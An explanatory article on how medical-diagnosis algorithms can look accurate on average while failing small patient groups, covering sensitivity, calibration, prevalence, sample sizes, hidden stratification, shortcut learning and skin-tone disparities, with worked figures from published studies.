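# Reliability of medical-diagnosis algorithms across all patients

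## What diagnostic algorithms do and how their accuracy is measured

A diagnostic algorithm is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a typed description of symptoms, and returns a finding about disease. The finding can be a yes or no, a probability, or advice about what to do next. Most current programs are built with machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches the known diagnoses in a large number of past cases as closely as possible. The developers then test the program on further cases and report the share of all test cases it got right. That share can be high even if the program repeatedly fails in a small group of patients, such as those with a rare form of the disease. Researchers who work on reliability across all patients study how such failures arise and how far they can be found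 or prevented.

By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Authorisation does not prove that a device improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026) reports that only 3 of 1,357 cleared devices had been tested for this effect, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The FDA's list also understates how much software is in use, because US law's definition of a device excludes certain programs that give health professionals recommendations whose basis they can check, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

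### Four kinds of system

Image-reading algorithms look for signs of disease in X-rays, CT scans, photographs of the skin and similar images. One common use, which MedTech Dive mentions in its survey of the FDA's list, is triaging CT scans for serious conditions. Such software might check each new head scan for bleeding and move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so if the software misses a bleed, the radiologist reads that scan in the usual order.

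A risk score condenses a patient's health record into a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that follows an infection. Its second version gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score alerts staff. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, according to company figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports those figures along with the researchers' own test of the updated model at four US health systems.

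Autonomous screening systems give a result that no clinician reviews. The first that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine was IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, and an algorithm checks whether they are good enough. Separate detectors then look for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings into a single disease level. The output is "more than mild retinopathy detected", "not detected" or "insufficient quality". A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist. A patient with a negative result should return in twelve months, according to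 *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, which gives the product's current name as LumineticsCore. A false negative can therefore delay treatment by a year.

People can describe a symptom such as chest pain in their own words to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the reply suggests causes and says how urgently to seek care. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device built on this kind of generative AI, so the count of 1,614 excludes these tools. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering how to regulate them, and that its August 2026 discussion paper discusses the danger of advice that is too relaxed or too alarming. Advising less urgent care than the patient needs is called under-triage, and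 it is the chatbot's counterpart of a missed diagnosis. Because a chatbot produces prose and no score, researchers have to sort each reply into a category such as "emergency" or "stay at home" before they can measure under-triage.

### From score to decision

ADNEX, a model for women about to have surgery for an ovarian tumour, uses the patient's age, a blood marker and ultrasound findings to estimate the probability that the tumour is malignant. The surgeon can use that estimate to choose between an advanced operation, suited to cancer, and a conservative one.

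Suppose ADNEX estimates a woman's risk of cancer at 12%. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%, so ADNEX flags her and the surgeon plans the advanced operation. A hospital with a threshold of 20% would clear her and plan the smaller operation from the same score. The higher threshold misses a cancer if her tumour is malignant, and the lower one leads to a needlessly extensive operation if it is benign.

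Across many patients, lowering the threshold flags more people, some sick and some healthy. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more sick people. Reducing both errors at once requires a model whose scores better separate the sick from the healthy.

Choosing a threshold requires a medical judgement about which error is worse. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a real cancer. At 5% the limit is nineteen, and at 40% it is three for every two cancers. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals can treat the same woman differently even if both read the model correctly.

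### The measures on one worked table

Van Calster and colleagues applied the 10% threshold to 894 women, of whom 434 turned out to have a malignant tumour.

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (estimate of 10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Cleared (estimate below 10%) | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The miss rate is the remaining 5%, or 20 women. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both figures are calculated from the true diagnosis, which a doctor doesn't yet know when the system flags a patient. The doctor therefore needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

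Overall accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly, is 79%. Missed cancers and unnecessary operations count equally in that figure, although hardly any surgeon or patient would consider them equally serious.

Unlike all of these numbers, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not change with the threshold. It is the chance that the system gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one. The table contains 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs, and ADNEX ranked about 91% of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.91. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

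The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated risks match observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. ADNEX ranked the 894 women well, but its risk estimates were too low on average, and the women had 23% more cancers than those estimates predicted. At a fixed threshold, low estimates cause missed cancers. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, while the ranking stayed the same. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* notes that good ranking with poor calibration is a familiar result when a model moves to a new setting.

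These figures also depend on which patients are counted. In the IDx-DR trial, 852 people had a reference diagnosis from expert graders, and the system returned "insufficient quality" for 33 of them. Declining to answer is called abstention, and the answer rate, the share of cases that get an answer, was 96%. Among the 819 people who got an answer, the system flagged 173 of the 198 with the disease, a sensitivity of 87%. Ten of the 33 without an answer also had the disease. If the clinic sends them to a specialist anyway, no harm follows, but if it sends them home, the system has in effect caught 173 of 208 people with the disease, or 83%. The sepsis study left out a larger share of cases. The Epic model gives no usable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the analysis excluded 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan for that reason.

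### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease, and it can change the meaning of a positive result completely. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and give it to 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. It flags 180 of the ill and 80 of the 800 healthy, so 180 of 260 flagged people have the disease, a positive predictive value of 69%. Now give it to 1,000 people of whom ten are ill. It flags nine of the ten, and also 99 of the 990 healthy. Nine in 108 is about 8%. In general:

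positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it does not reflect the difference between them. At 1% prevalence, a program that declared everyone free of the disease would be 99% accurate but miss every patient who has it. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes this problem for rare conditions in general.

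The sepsis study shows the same effect in practice. At each health system, Wong and colleagues picked the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity, so the model missed 40% of sepsis cases. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But only 20% of the patients it flagged at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because only 1.8% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% of Oregon's.

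The share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is, so a trial's figure may not apply to an ordinary clinic. In the IDx-DR trial, 73% of positive results were correct, but about 24% of participants had the disease, partly because the trial deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 30% of positive results would be correct in a clinic where 5% of patients had the disease.

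### Average, group and individual

A subgroup is a set of patients who share a feature, such as an age band, skin tone, disease subtype, make of scanner or hospital. A tail case is a patient of a type that is rare in the data used to build or test the system. The same person can therefore be a tail case for one system and a typical case for another. Only 12 of the 819 people in the IDx-DR analysis were Asian, so an Asian patient in the United States is a tail case for that trial. Twelve people are too few to measure the system's accuracy for Asian patients with confidence.

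Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or images a system was built on and those it is used on. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to the trial's stricter reference standard, which made the test harder but is not a distribution shift. The trial did involve shifts as well, because its patients were less selected and clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs. The sepsis scores also varied between sites. The threshold for 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, although each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would have triggered an alert only at Michigan.

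People tend to use the word "reliable" for three claims without separating them: that a system is good on average, for every named group, and for every individual. The accuracy figures above all support the first claim, but they can be correct even when the second is false. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk and 200 of them have the disease. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but the patients might consist of one group of 800 with 120 cases and another of 200 with 80 cases, which puts the true rates at 15% and 40%. *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) makes the general point that we may learn little about the members of a subgroup from calibration over a whole population.

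Supporting the claim about groups requires listing the groups and checking each one. Wong and colleagues did so for age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major deviation beyond what differing rates of sepsis would explain. They did not separate patients who developed sepsis in hospital from those who arrived with it, and they suspect that the model does worse for those who developed it in hospital. A stricter approach, multicalibration, requires good calibration within every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) presents it as a compromise between guarantees for the whole population and guarantees for each person. Multicalibration still depends on which groups are in the collection, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) argues that it can overlook groups nobody chose.

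The claim about individuals is much harder to support, and its meaning is in some doubt. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a truly individual risk does not exist. A stated risk is the frequency of disease among people who share certain recorded features. Everyone belongs to countless such groups, so recording different features gives a different risk. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of features "practically unachievable".

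Barreñada and colleagues also measured how much reasonable models can disagree. They trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying the statistical method, the handling of measurements, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients, and applied all of them to the same 100 women. The average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93. But even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one woman. At the 10% threshold, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about what to do. When only the random sample varied, the span fell to 4 points and the disagreement to 1%, so more data of the same kind would not have eliminated the wider spread. The larger training sets were synthetic, and the spread depends on which variations count as reasonable. The researchers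 think they have understated it, because they used the same six input features in every model.

They argue that better decisions on average are still enough to justify using such a model, provided doctors are open with patients about the uncertainty. The argument is sound when an error for one patient is unrelated to errors for others. It is weaker if the errors are concentrated in one group, because the same people are then harmed each time while the average still looks good.

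## Why a good average says little about small groups

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 95% for 99% of the patients with a disease and 50% for the other 1%. Its overall sensitivity is:

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 50% = 94.55%

The system misses half of the small group, yet its overall sensitivity drops only from 95% to 94.55%, a difference no ordinary test would detect. Even with 434 diseased patients, as in the ADNEX test, chance alone can move a sensitivity of 95% by about two points in either direction. Investigators would need about 19,000 diseased patients for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. They would also have to know in advance to expect 95%, and they still could not tell from a significant result which patients the system was missing.

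### The worst case behind an average

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the lowest sensitivity a group could have. In the worst case, every patient the system misses belongs to that group. If the overall sensitivity is S and the group makes up a share x of the diseased patients, then:

minimum sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) ÷ x

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) give this formula in the supplement to *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, their survey of radiology software. In the studies they collected, sensitivity averaged 84% and women made up an average of 47% of patients, so sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. The possible range widens quickly as groups get smaller. With an overall sensitivity of 95%, sensitivity could be as low as 64% for Asian patients (14% of patients in a typical study), 49% for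 Black patients (9.8%) and 26% for Hispanic patients (6.8%).

If a group's share of all patients with a disease is no larger than an algorithm's overall miss rate, the algorithm could have missed every case in that group. ADNEX would have had the same 95% sensitivity if the 20 women whose cancers it missed had been all the cancer patients from one hospital.

Errors are rarely so concentrated, so the formula shows only what is possible for a given average, not what is likely. It also requires the group's share of diseased patients. Walston and colleagues used its share of all patients instead, which is the same only if the disease is equally common in every group.

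### How many patients a clean result takes

Only patients from the group itself can narrow that range. The best result they can give is no misses at all. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the system flags all of n diseased patients is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Even if all 12 Asian participants in the IDx-DR analysis had had the disease and the system had flagged every one, its true miss rate could still have been 22%.

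Showing that a system misses under 5% of diseased patients takes 59 such patients tested without a miss, and showing a rate under 1% takes 299. If the system misses one patient, showing a rate under 5% takes 93. Planning for exactly 59 is risky for the developer, because even a system with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 patients without a miss.

Finding enough patients who belong to a small group and have the disease is expensive. If the group is 1% of the population and 0.5% of its members have the disease, only one person in 20,000 meets both conditions. A study that recruits without screening for either would need about 1.2 million people to find 59 such patients.

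Enriched sampling reduces the number of people a study needs to 11,800 if it recruits only members of the group, and to 59 if it recruits only members already diagnosed. But diagnosed patients tend to be those whose disease was easy to find, with larger tumours or clearer symptoms, so the system's sensitivity will look better than it would be in screening. The disease is also more common in such a sample than in the population, which distorts the positive predictive value. Investigators can correct this distortion if they selected people at random with known probabilities, by weighting each person by one divided by their probability of selection. They can't calculate these weights if they took whichever patients they could find.

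Enrichment can also make a system look worse. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, set aside a test set from 41,168 chest X-rays, with 35 examples of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups where possible. Their model's average AUROC was 0.79 on this set and 0.84 on an ordinary random sample. They had expected a drop because they built the test set to be diverse and difficult. The 0.79 is useful for comparing groups but does not estimate how the model would do on a hospital's usual patients. Even if the model missed none of the 35 patients with a given label in a group, its true miss rate for them could still be 8%.

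### Confidence intervals for small groups

When the system does miss someone, the investigator needs a confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down in small groups. If the system flags 18 of 20 diseased patients, it gives a range of 77% to 103%. If the system flags all 20, it gives 100% to 100%, as though 20 patients had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids both absurdities. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

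[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For an observed sensitivity of 90%, it gives these ranges:

| Diseased patients in the group | Flagged | Wilson interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

Comparing two groups takes more patients than measuring one, because both figures are uncertain. Walston and colleagues give an example for software that detects tuberculosis. If its sensitivity is 95% in one sex and 85% in the other, a study needs about 140 people of each sex with tuberculosis to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study must include 1,399 patients of each sex. (Their supplement labels the calculation a Wilson interval, but it is the standard formula for comparing two proportions.) The study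 they were checking had only 132 people with tuberculosis in total, fewer than the number needed for one sex.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) show in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that the total sample is smallest when each group's share is proportional to the variability of its result, so an equal split is not always best. Sensitivity is most variable near 50% and least variable near 100%, so in the tuberculosis example about 62% of the patients should come from the group with the lower sensitivity. The auditor has to guess which group that is or run a small pilot study first.

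### Combinations of attributes

A system may do well for women, for older patients and for each make of scanner, but fail for older women scanned on one make. Checking every combination soon requires more patients than any dataset has. Five attributes with four levels each give 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. Including 59 diseased patients in each would require 60,416 diseased patients. At a prevalence of 0.5%, that means sampling about 12 million people, assuming the diseased patients are spread evenly across the combinations.

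*SureMap* (2024) describes how fast group sizes fall as an evaluator adds attributes. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives an example from a standard dataset on incomes, where some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one.

The software that Sutariya and Petersen built handles this by letting the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. Lum and colleagues object to dropping small groups because the people left out are often those other institutions already serve badly. Merging small groups creates a similar problem. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, had earlier audited a COVID-19 risk score with a category for "all other races", which put Asian and American Indian patients together. They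 later considered that category nearly useless because it would hide any difference between the two groups.

### Mistaking noise for a failing group

Checking many small groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups each have 50 diseased patients and the true sensitivity is 90% in every group, the lowest measured sensitivity will typically be about 82% and the highest about 97%, by chance alone. Someone who sees only these results might report a gap of 15 points and retrain a system that detects disease equally well in all the groups.

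Lum and colleagues show that this affects most of the usual summaries of inequality between groups, including the gap between best and worst. For the variance, the size of the error has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

In the example the true variance is zero, but the observed sensitivities will still have a standard deviation of about four points. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance corrects this. Lum and colleagues add a second correction for the extra noise added by resampling the data to get a confidence interval. When they applied the method to the income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

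Testing many groups also requires a statistical correction. If an investigator tests 20 identical groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group's p-value must fall below 0.25%. The Holm–Bonferroni version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

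Corrections for multiple testing make real failures easier to miss. Suppose a group has a true sensitivity of 75%, and the investigator compares its 50 diseased patients with a benchmark of 90%. A single uncorrected test would detect the problem about 84% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, that falls to 49% for 20 groups and 16% for 1,024 groups. Investigators can reduce this problem by running fewer tests. Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests, while Sutariya and Petersen run one test per group, comparing its patients with those who differ on every attribute that defines the group. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men of 25 and over. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results.

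The choice of measure can hide a difference between groups or create one. In the chest X-ray study, the share of ill patients whom the model labeled as having no finding differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUROC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well within each group, but the threshold shared by all groups fell at a different point in each group's range of scores. In a study of skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups, but the AUROC again did not. The difference in accuracy apparently arose because prevalence differed between the groups.

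### Borrowing strength from other groups

Treating each group in isolation ignores the fact that the same system usually performs similarly across groups. Statisticians can use this to steady a noisy estimate by pulling it towards the others. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, adapt a method from survey research, where national samples often contain few people from any one district. In its simplest form:

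estimate = γ × (the group's own result) + (1 − γ) × (the result expected from other groups)

γ = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the true variance between groups and d is the sampling variance of the group's own result. A large group has a small d, so γ is close to 1 and the estimate depends mostly on the group's own data. When a group is small, d is large and the estimate depends mostly on data from the other groups. Kawano and colleagues tested smoothed estimates on a benchmark of AI tasks and on rated chatbot conversations, and found them more accurate than estimating each group separately.

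Researchers have more experience with this idea in clinical trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance already proposes such methods for estimating a drug's effect in subgroups, and cites simulations in which they had a substantially lower mean squared error than standard estimates. But that error is averaged over groups, so a method can lower it and still do worse for a group in which the drug's effect really is different.

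Suppose the investigator has 20 diseased patients from the failing group described at the start of this section, and the system flagged 10 of them. Other groups have an average sensitivity of 95% and typically differ from each other by about 5 points. Then σ² is 0.0025, d is 0.0125 and γ is one sixth, so the smoothed sensitivity is 87.5%, which would not cause alarm. With 500 patients and the same 50% result, it would be 57.5%. Borrowing therefore helps reduce false alarms, but it is a poor way to find a rare, severe failure unless the investigator also looks at the group's own figures.

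Borrowing data from other groups also cannot make up for having too few patients in a group. When Wastvedt and colleagues returned to the COVID-19 score, they had 3,649 patients, of whom 1.5% were American Indian or Alaska Native. The older method estimated an implausible 100% miss rate for this group and could not produce an interval. Their new method, which drew on data from the other groups, produced one that ran from 0 to 100%. They had also prepared records from 8,449 more patients in the same health system, but by the procedure's measure these were of so little help that they received a weight of 0.004 out of 1. The new method did substantially narrow the interval for Black patients, who were 13.9% of the total.

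### What sample-size research asks for

The calculations so far concern testing a finished system. Developers face a related problem earlier, because a model learns little about kinds of patients who are rare in its training data. According to *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2025), most AI studies in healthcare give no reason for the size of their datasets, and many of the datasets are too small.

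Older formulas for the minimum sample size are designed for good performance over the whole population. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, ask how precise the risk estimate will be for each kind of patient. In one example, a model predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no risk factors. With the 453 patients that the older formulas require, people with one uncommon combination of risk factors and a true risk of 49% would have an uncertainty interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points or less for everyone requires 9,126 patients, about twenty times as many.

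The larger number of patients may be unnecessary. Doctors might offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, and an interval from 28% to 70% lies entirely above that, so they would make the same decision anywhere in that range. If the threshold were 20%, the researchers estimate that about 1,224 patients would be enough for most people to get a stable decision.

The paper's second example, a model of acute kidney injury in intensive care, shows how uncertainty can differ between ethnic groups. When ethnicity is an input, the older criteria require 795 patients. At that size, the average uncertainty interval would be 13 points wide for White patients and 35 points for Asian patients. The average over everyone would be 17 points, which hides the difference because most of the patients are White. Leaving ethnicity out of the model makes the widths almost equal, but only because the calculation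 then assumes that the other inputs predict kidney injury in the same way in every ethnic group. If that assumption is false, the model's predictions for Asian patients can be wrong even though their intervals are narrow.

*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) replaces earlier sample-size formulas with simulation, so developers can use the approach with any machine-learning method. They can also choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% probability that the finished model will meet a chosen standard. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to studies that test an existing model in new places, and researchers can run the calculation separately for a minority group. In simulations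 reported in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026), some models needed up to twice the usual minimum sample size to make up for missing values.

### Whether large datasets solve the problem

Hospitals now hold records on millions of people, and larger datasets do help. The kidney-injury researchers had 20,413 patients available, which largely removed their concern about imprecise estimates for ethnic minorities, although only 508 of the patients were Asian. But even a million records can include too few cases from a small group. At a prevalence of 0.5%, they contain 5,000 people with the disease, and a group that is 1% of the population contributes 50 of them, still short of the 59 needed.

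Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, tested the reply directly. They used records of 23,034 American heart-attack patients to train five kinds of model that predict death within 30 days. For each patient they then calculated an effective sample size, roughly the number of similar patients on whom the prediction rests:

effective sample size = p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the predicted risk

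The variance measures how much the patient's predicted risk changes when the model is refitted many times on simulated data. If a predicted risk of 20% has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across these refits, it is about as uncertain as a rate estimated from ten people.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a restrained form of logistic regression) | 1,930 | 59 |
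| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 4 | 1 |

All five models had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 on patients from other countries, so these differences did not show up in the usual measure. The random forest ran on default settings, and tuning might have improved it. The estimates for the last three models were also slightly less accurate in simulations. Even so, logistic regression, which did best for the typical patient, based its prediction for one patient on the equivalent of 12 people out of 23,034.

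Large datasets can also be unrepresentative, and collecting more data in the same way does not fix this. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem using chatbot replies that users had rated. They drew samples in which rejected replies were about twice as likely to appear as others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. As the samples grew, the error stayed the same but the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Hospital records can be biased in a similar way, because patients whom a system clears are less likely to have the further tests that would reveal a missed disease. The records can therefore overstate sensitivity, especially in groups that get the least follow-up care.

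## Where errors in particular groups of patients come from

An algorithm can be less accurate for a group of patients because its training data included few of them, because their disease looks different, because their hospital works differently, or because the diagnoses in that data were wrong. These causes often overlap, and the size of the accuracy gap does not show which of them produced it. Developers need to know the cause because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

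### Disease subtypes that nobody labelled

One label in a medical dataset often covers several forms of a disease. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some at its edge. A model can match the label most of the time by recognising only the common and obvious forms. If nobody has recorded which patient has which form, the developers cannot see that the model misses the other forms. Large differences in accuracy between unlabelled subgroups are called hidden stratification.

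The term "hidden stratification" comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020). The researchers examined three models that read X-rays. A radiologist sorted the test images into subtypes, and the researchers measured accuracy for each one.

| What the model looks for | Measure | All cases | Weaker subgroups |
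|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 91.1% for cervical fractures, 90.0% for subtle fractures |
| Any abnormality in a limb | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.76 for degenerative joint disease |
| Collapsed lung | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.77 for patients without a chest drain |

The hip model missed only 12 of 643 fractures, but going by the reported rates, about 7 of those 12 were cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone and made up only 13% of the total. The model's sensitivity for subtle fractures was measured on only 38 cases, so the true value could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Even the top of that range is below the model's average sensitivity for all hip fractures.

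The result for collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, is more worrying. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had such a drain. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The drain had become a shortcut, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The model therefore did worst for patients without a drain, who most needed it because, unlike those with a drain, they might not have been diagnosed yet, and an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

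Such a shortcut can classify most patients correctly. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, used 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung. A chest tube was visible in 74% of the patients with the condition and 11% of the others. A program that reported a collapsed lung whenever a tube was visible, and only then, would classify 81% of these X-rays correctly, but it would miss every patient who had a collapsed lung and no tube.

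Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. They looked closely at the smallest quarter of the lung collapses, which are the hardest to see. They first trained only a simple final step, leaving each model unchanged. The best model found 97% of these small collapses in patients with a chest tube, but none of the eight did better than guessing in patients without one. After the researchers adjusted the foundation models too, the best found 72% of the small collapses in patients without a tube. None of the models could outline the escaped air well in either group, which suggests that their correct answers for patients with tubes did not come from seeing the air.

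The effect is weaker in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays paired with text. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that a visible drain raised the model's confidence in a collapsed lung even among patients without a collapsed lung. But its confidence was higher still for patients who had a collapsed lung, with or without a drain.

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) found no such weakness when they tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program that detects 124 findings, on 2,557 chest X-rays. For ordinary collapsed lungs its AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. No subgroup was worse than the average by more than the researchers' limit of 0.05. Annalise.ai, which makes the program, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors, not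 including Oakden-Rayner, were its employees or on secondment to it.

Both results may be correct. Annalise CXR's developers labelled drains as a separate finding, so their program had to learn to tell the tube from the disease. Seah and colleagues think this labelling explains the program's resilience. They point out that the largest drop in AUROC, 0.013, was in patients X-rayed lying down or half sitting, the only subgroup in the study that the training labels did not cover. Their evidence is limited, however, because only 65 of the ordinary collapsed lungs had no drain, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and an AUROC does not show how many patients the program misses at the threshold a hospital uses.

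Algorithms still have trouble with subtle forms of disease in newer tests. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* describes a test in several hospitals in two countries, with CT scans as the reference. The program did best on conspicuous findings such as collapsed lungs and fractures, and was less sensitive to faint or diffuse ones. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that mammography models more often missed architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after adjustment for age, race and breast density. Race and breast density had no significant association with missed findings, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have overlooked this weakness.

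*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) makes the same point about recorded attributes in general, and researchers have built algorithms that search for failing groups without them. Even when a group is recorded, the wrong measure can hide a model's errors in it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests a model that detects enlarged hearts. On 1,696 X-rays that also showed a collapsed lung, the model's accuracy was 95%, and its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for all patients. But it detected only 39% of the enlarged hearts, give or take 25 points. Few of these patients had an enlarged heart, so missing most of those who did barely affected the accuracy. The model may be no better for other patients, since the average of its sensitivity and specificity was about 70% both in this group and overall.

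### Skin tone, age and pregnancy

The same disease can look different in different patients. A dark mole stands out less on dark skin than on light skin, and inflammation that looks red on light skin can look brown or purple on dark skin. A model trained mostly on images of light skin has few examples from which to learn how the disease looks on dark skin.

To test for this, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images, the first public image set to combine diverse skin tones with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. The AUROCs of leading models were 29% to 40% lower on these images than in the models' original tests. They found that dark skin and uncommon diseases, both well represented in the set, each lowered performance. Training methods designed to make models more robust did not correct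 the problem unless the training images were also diverse.

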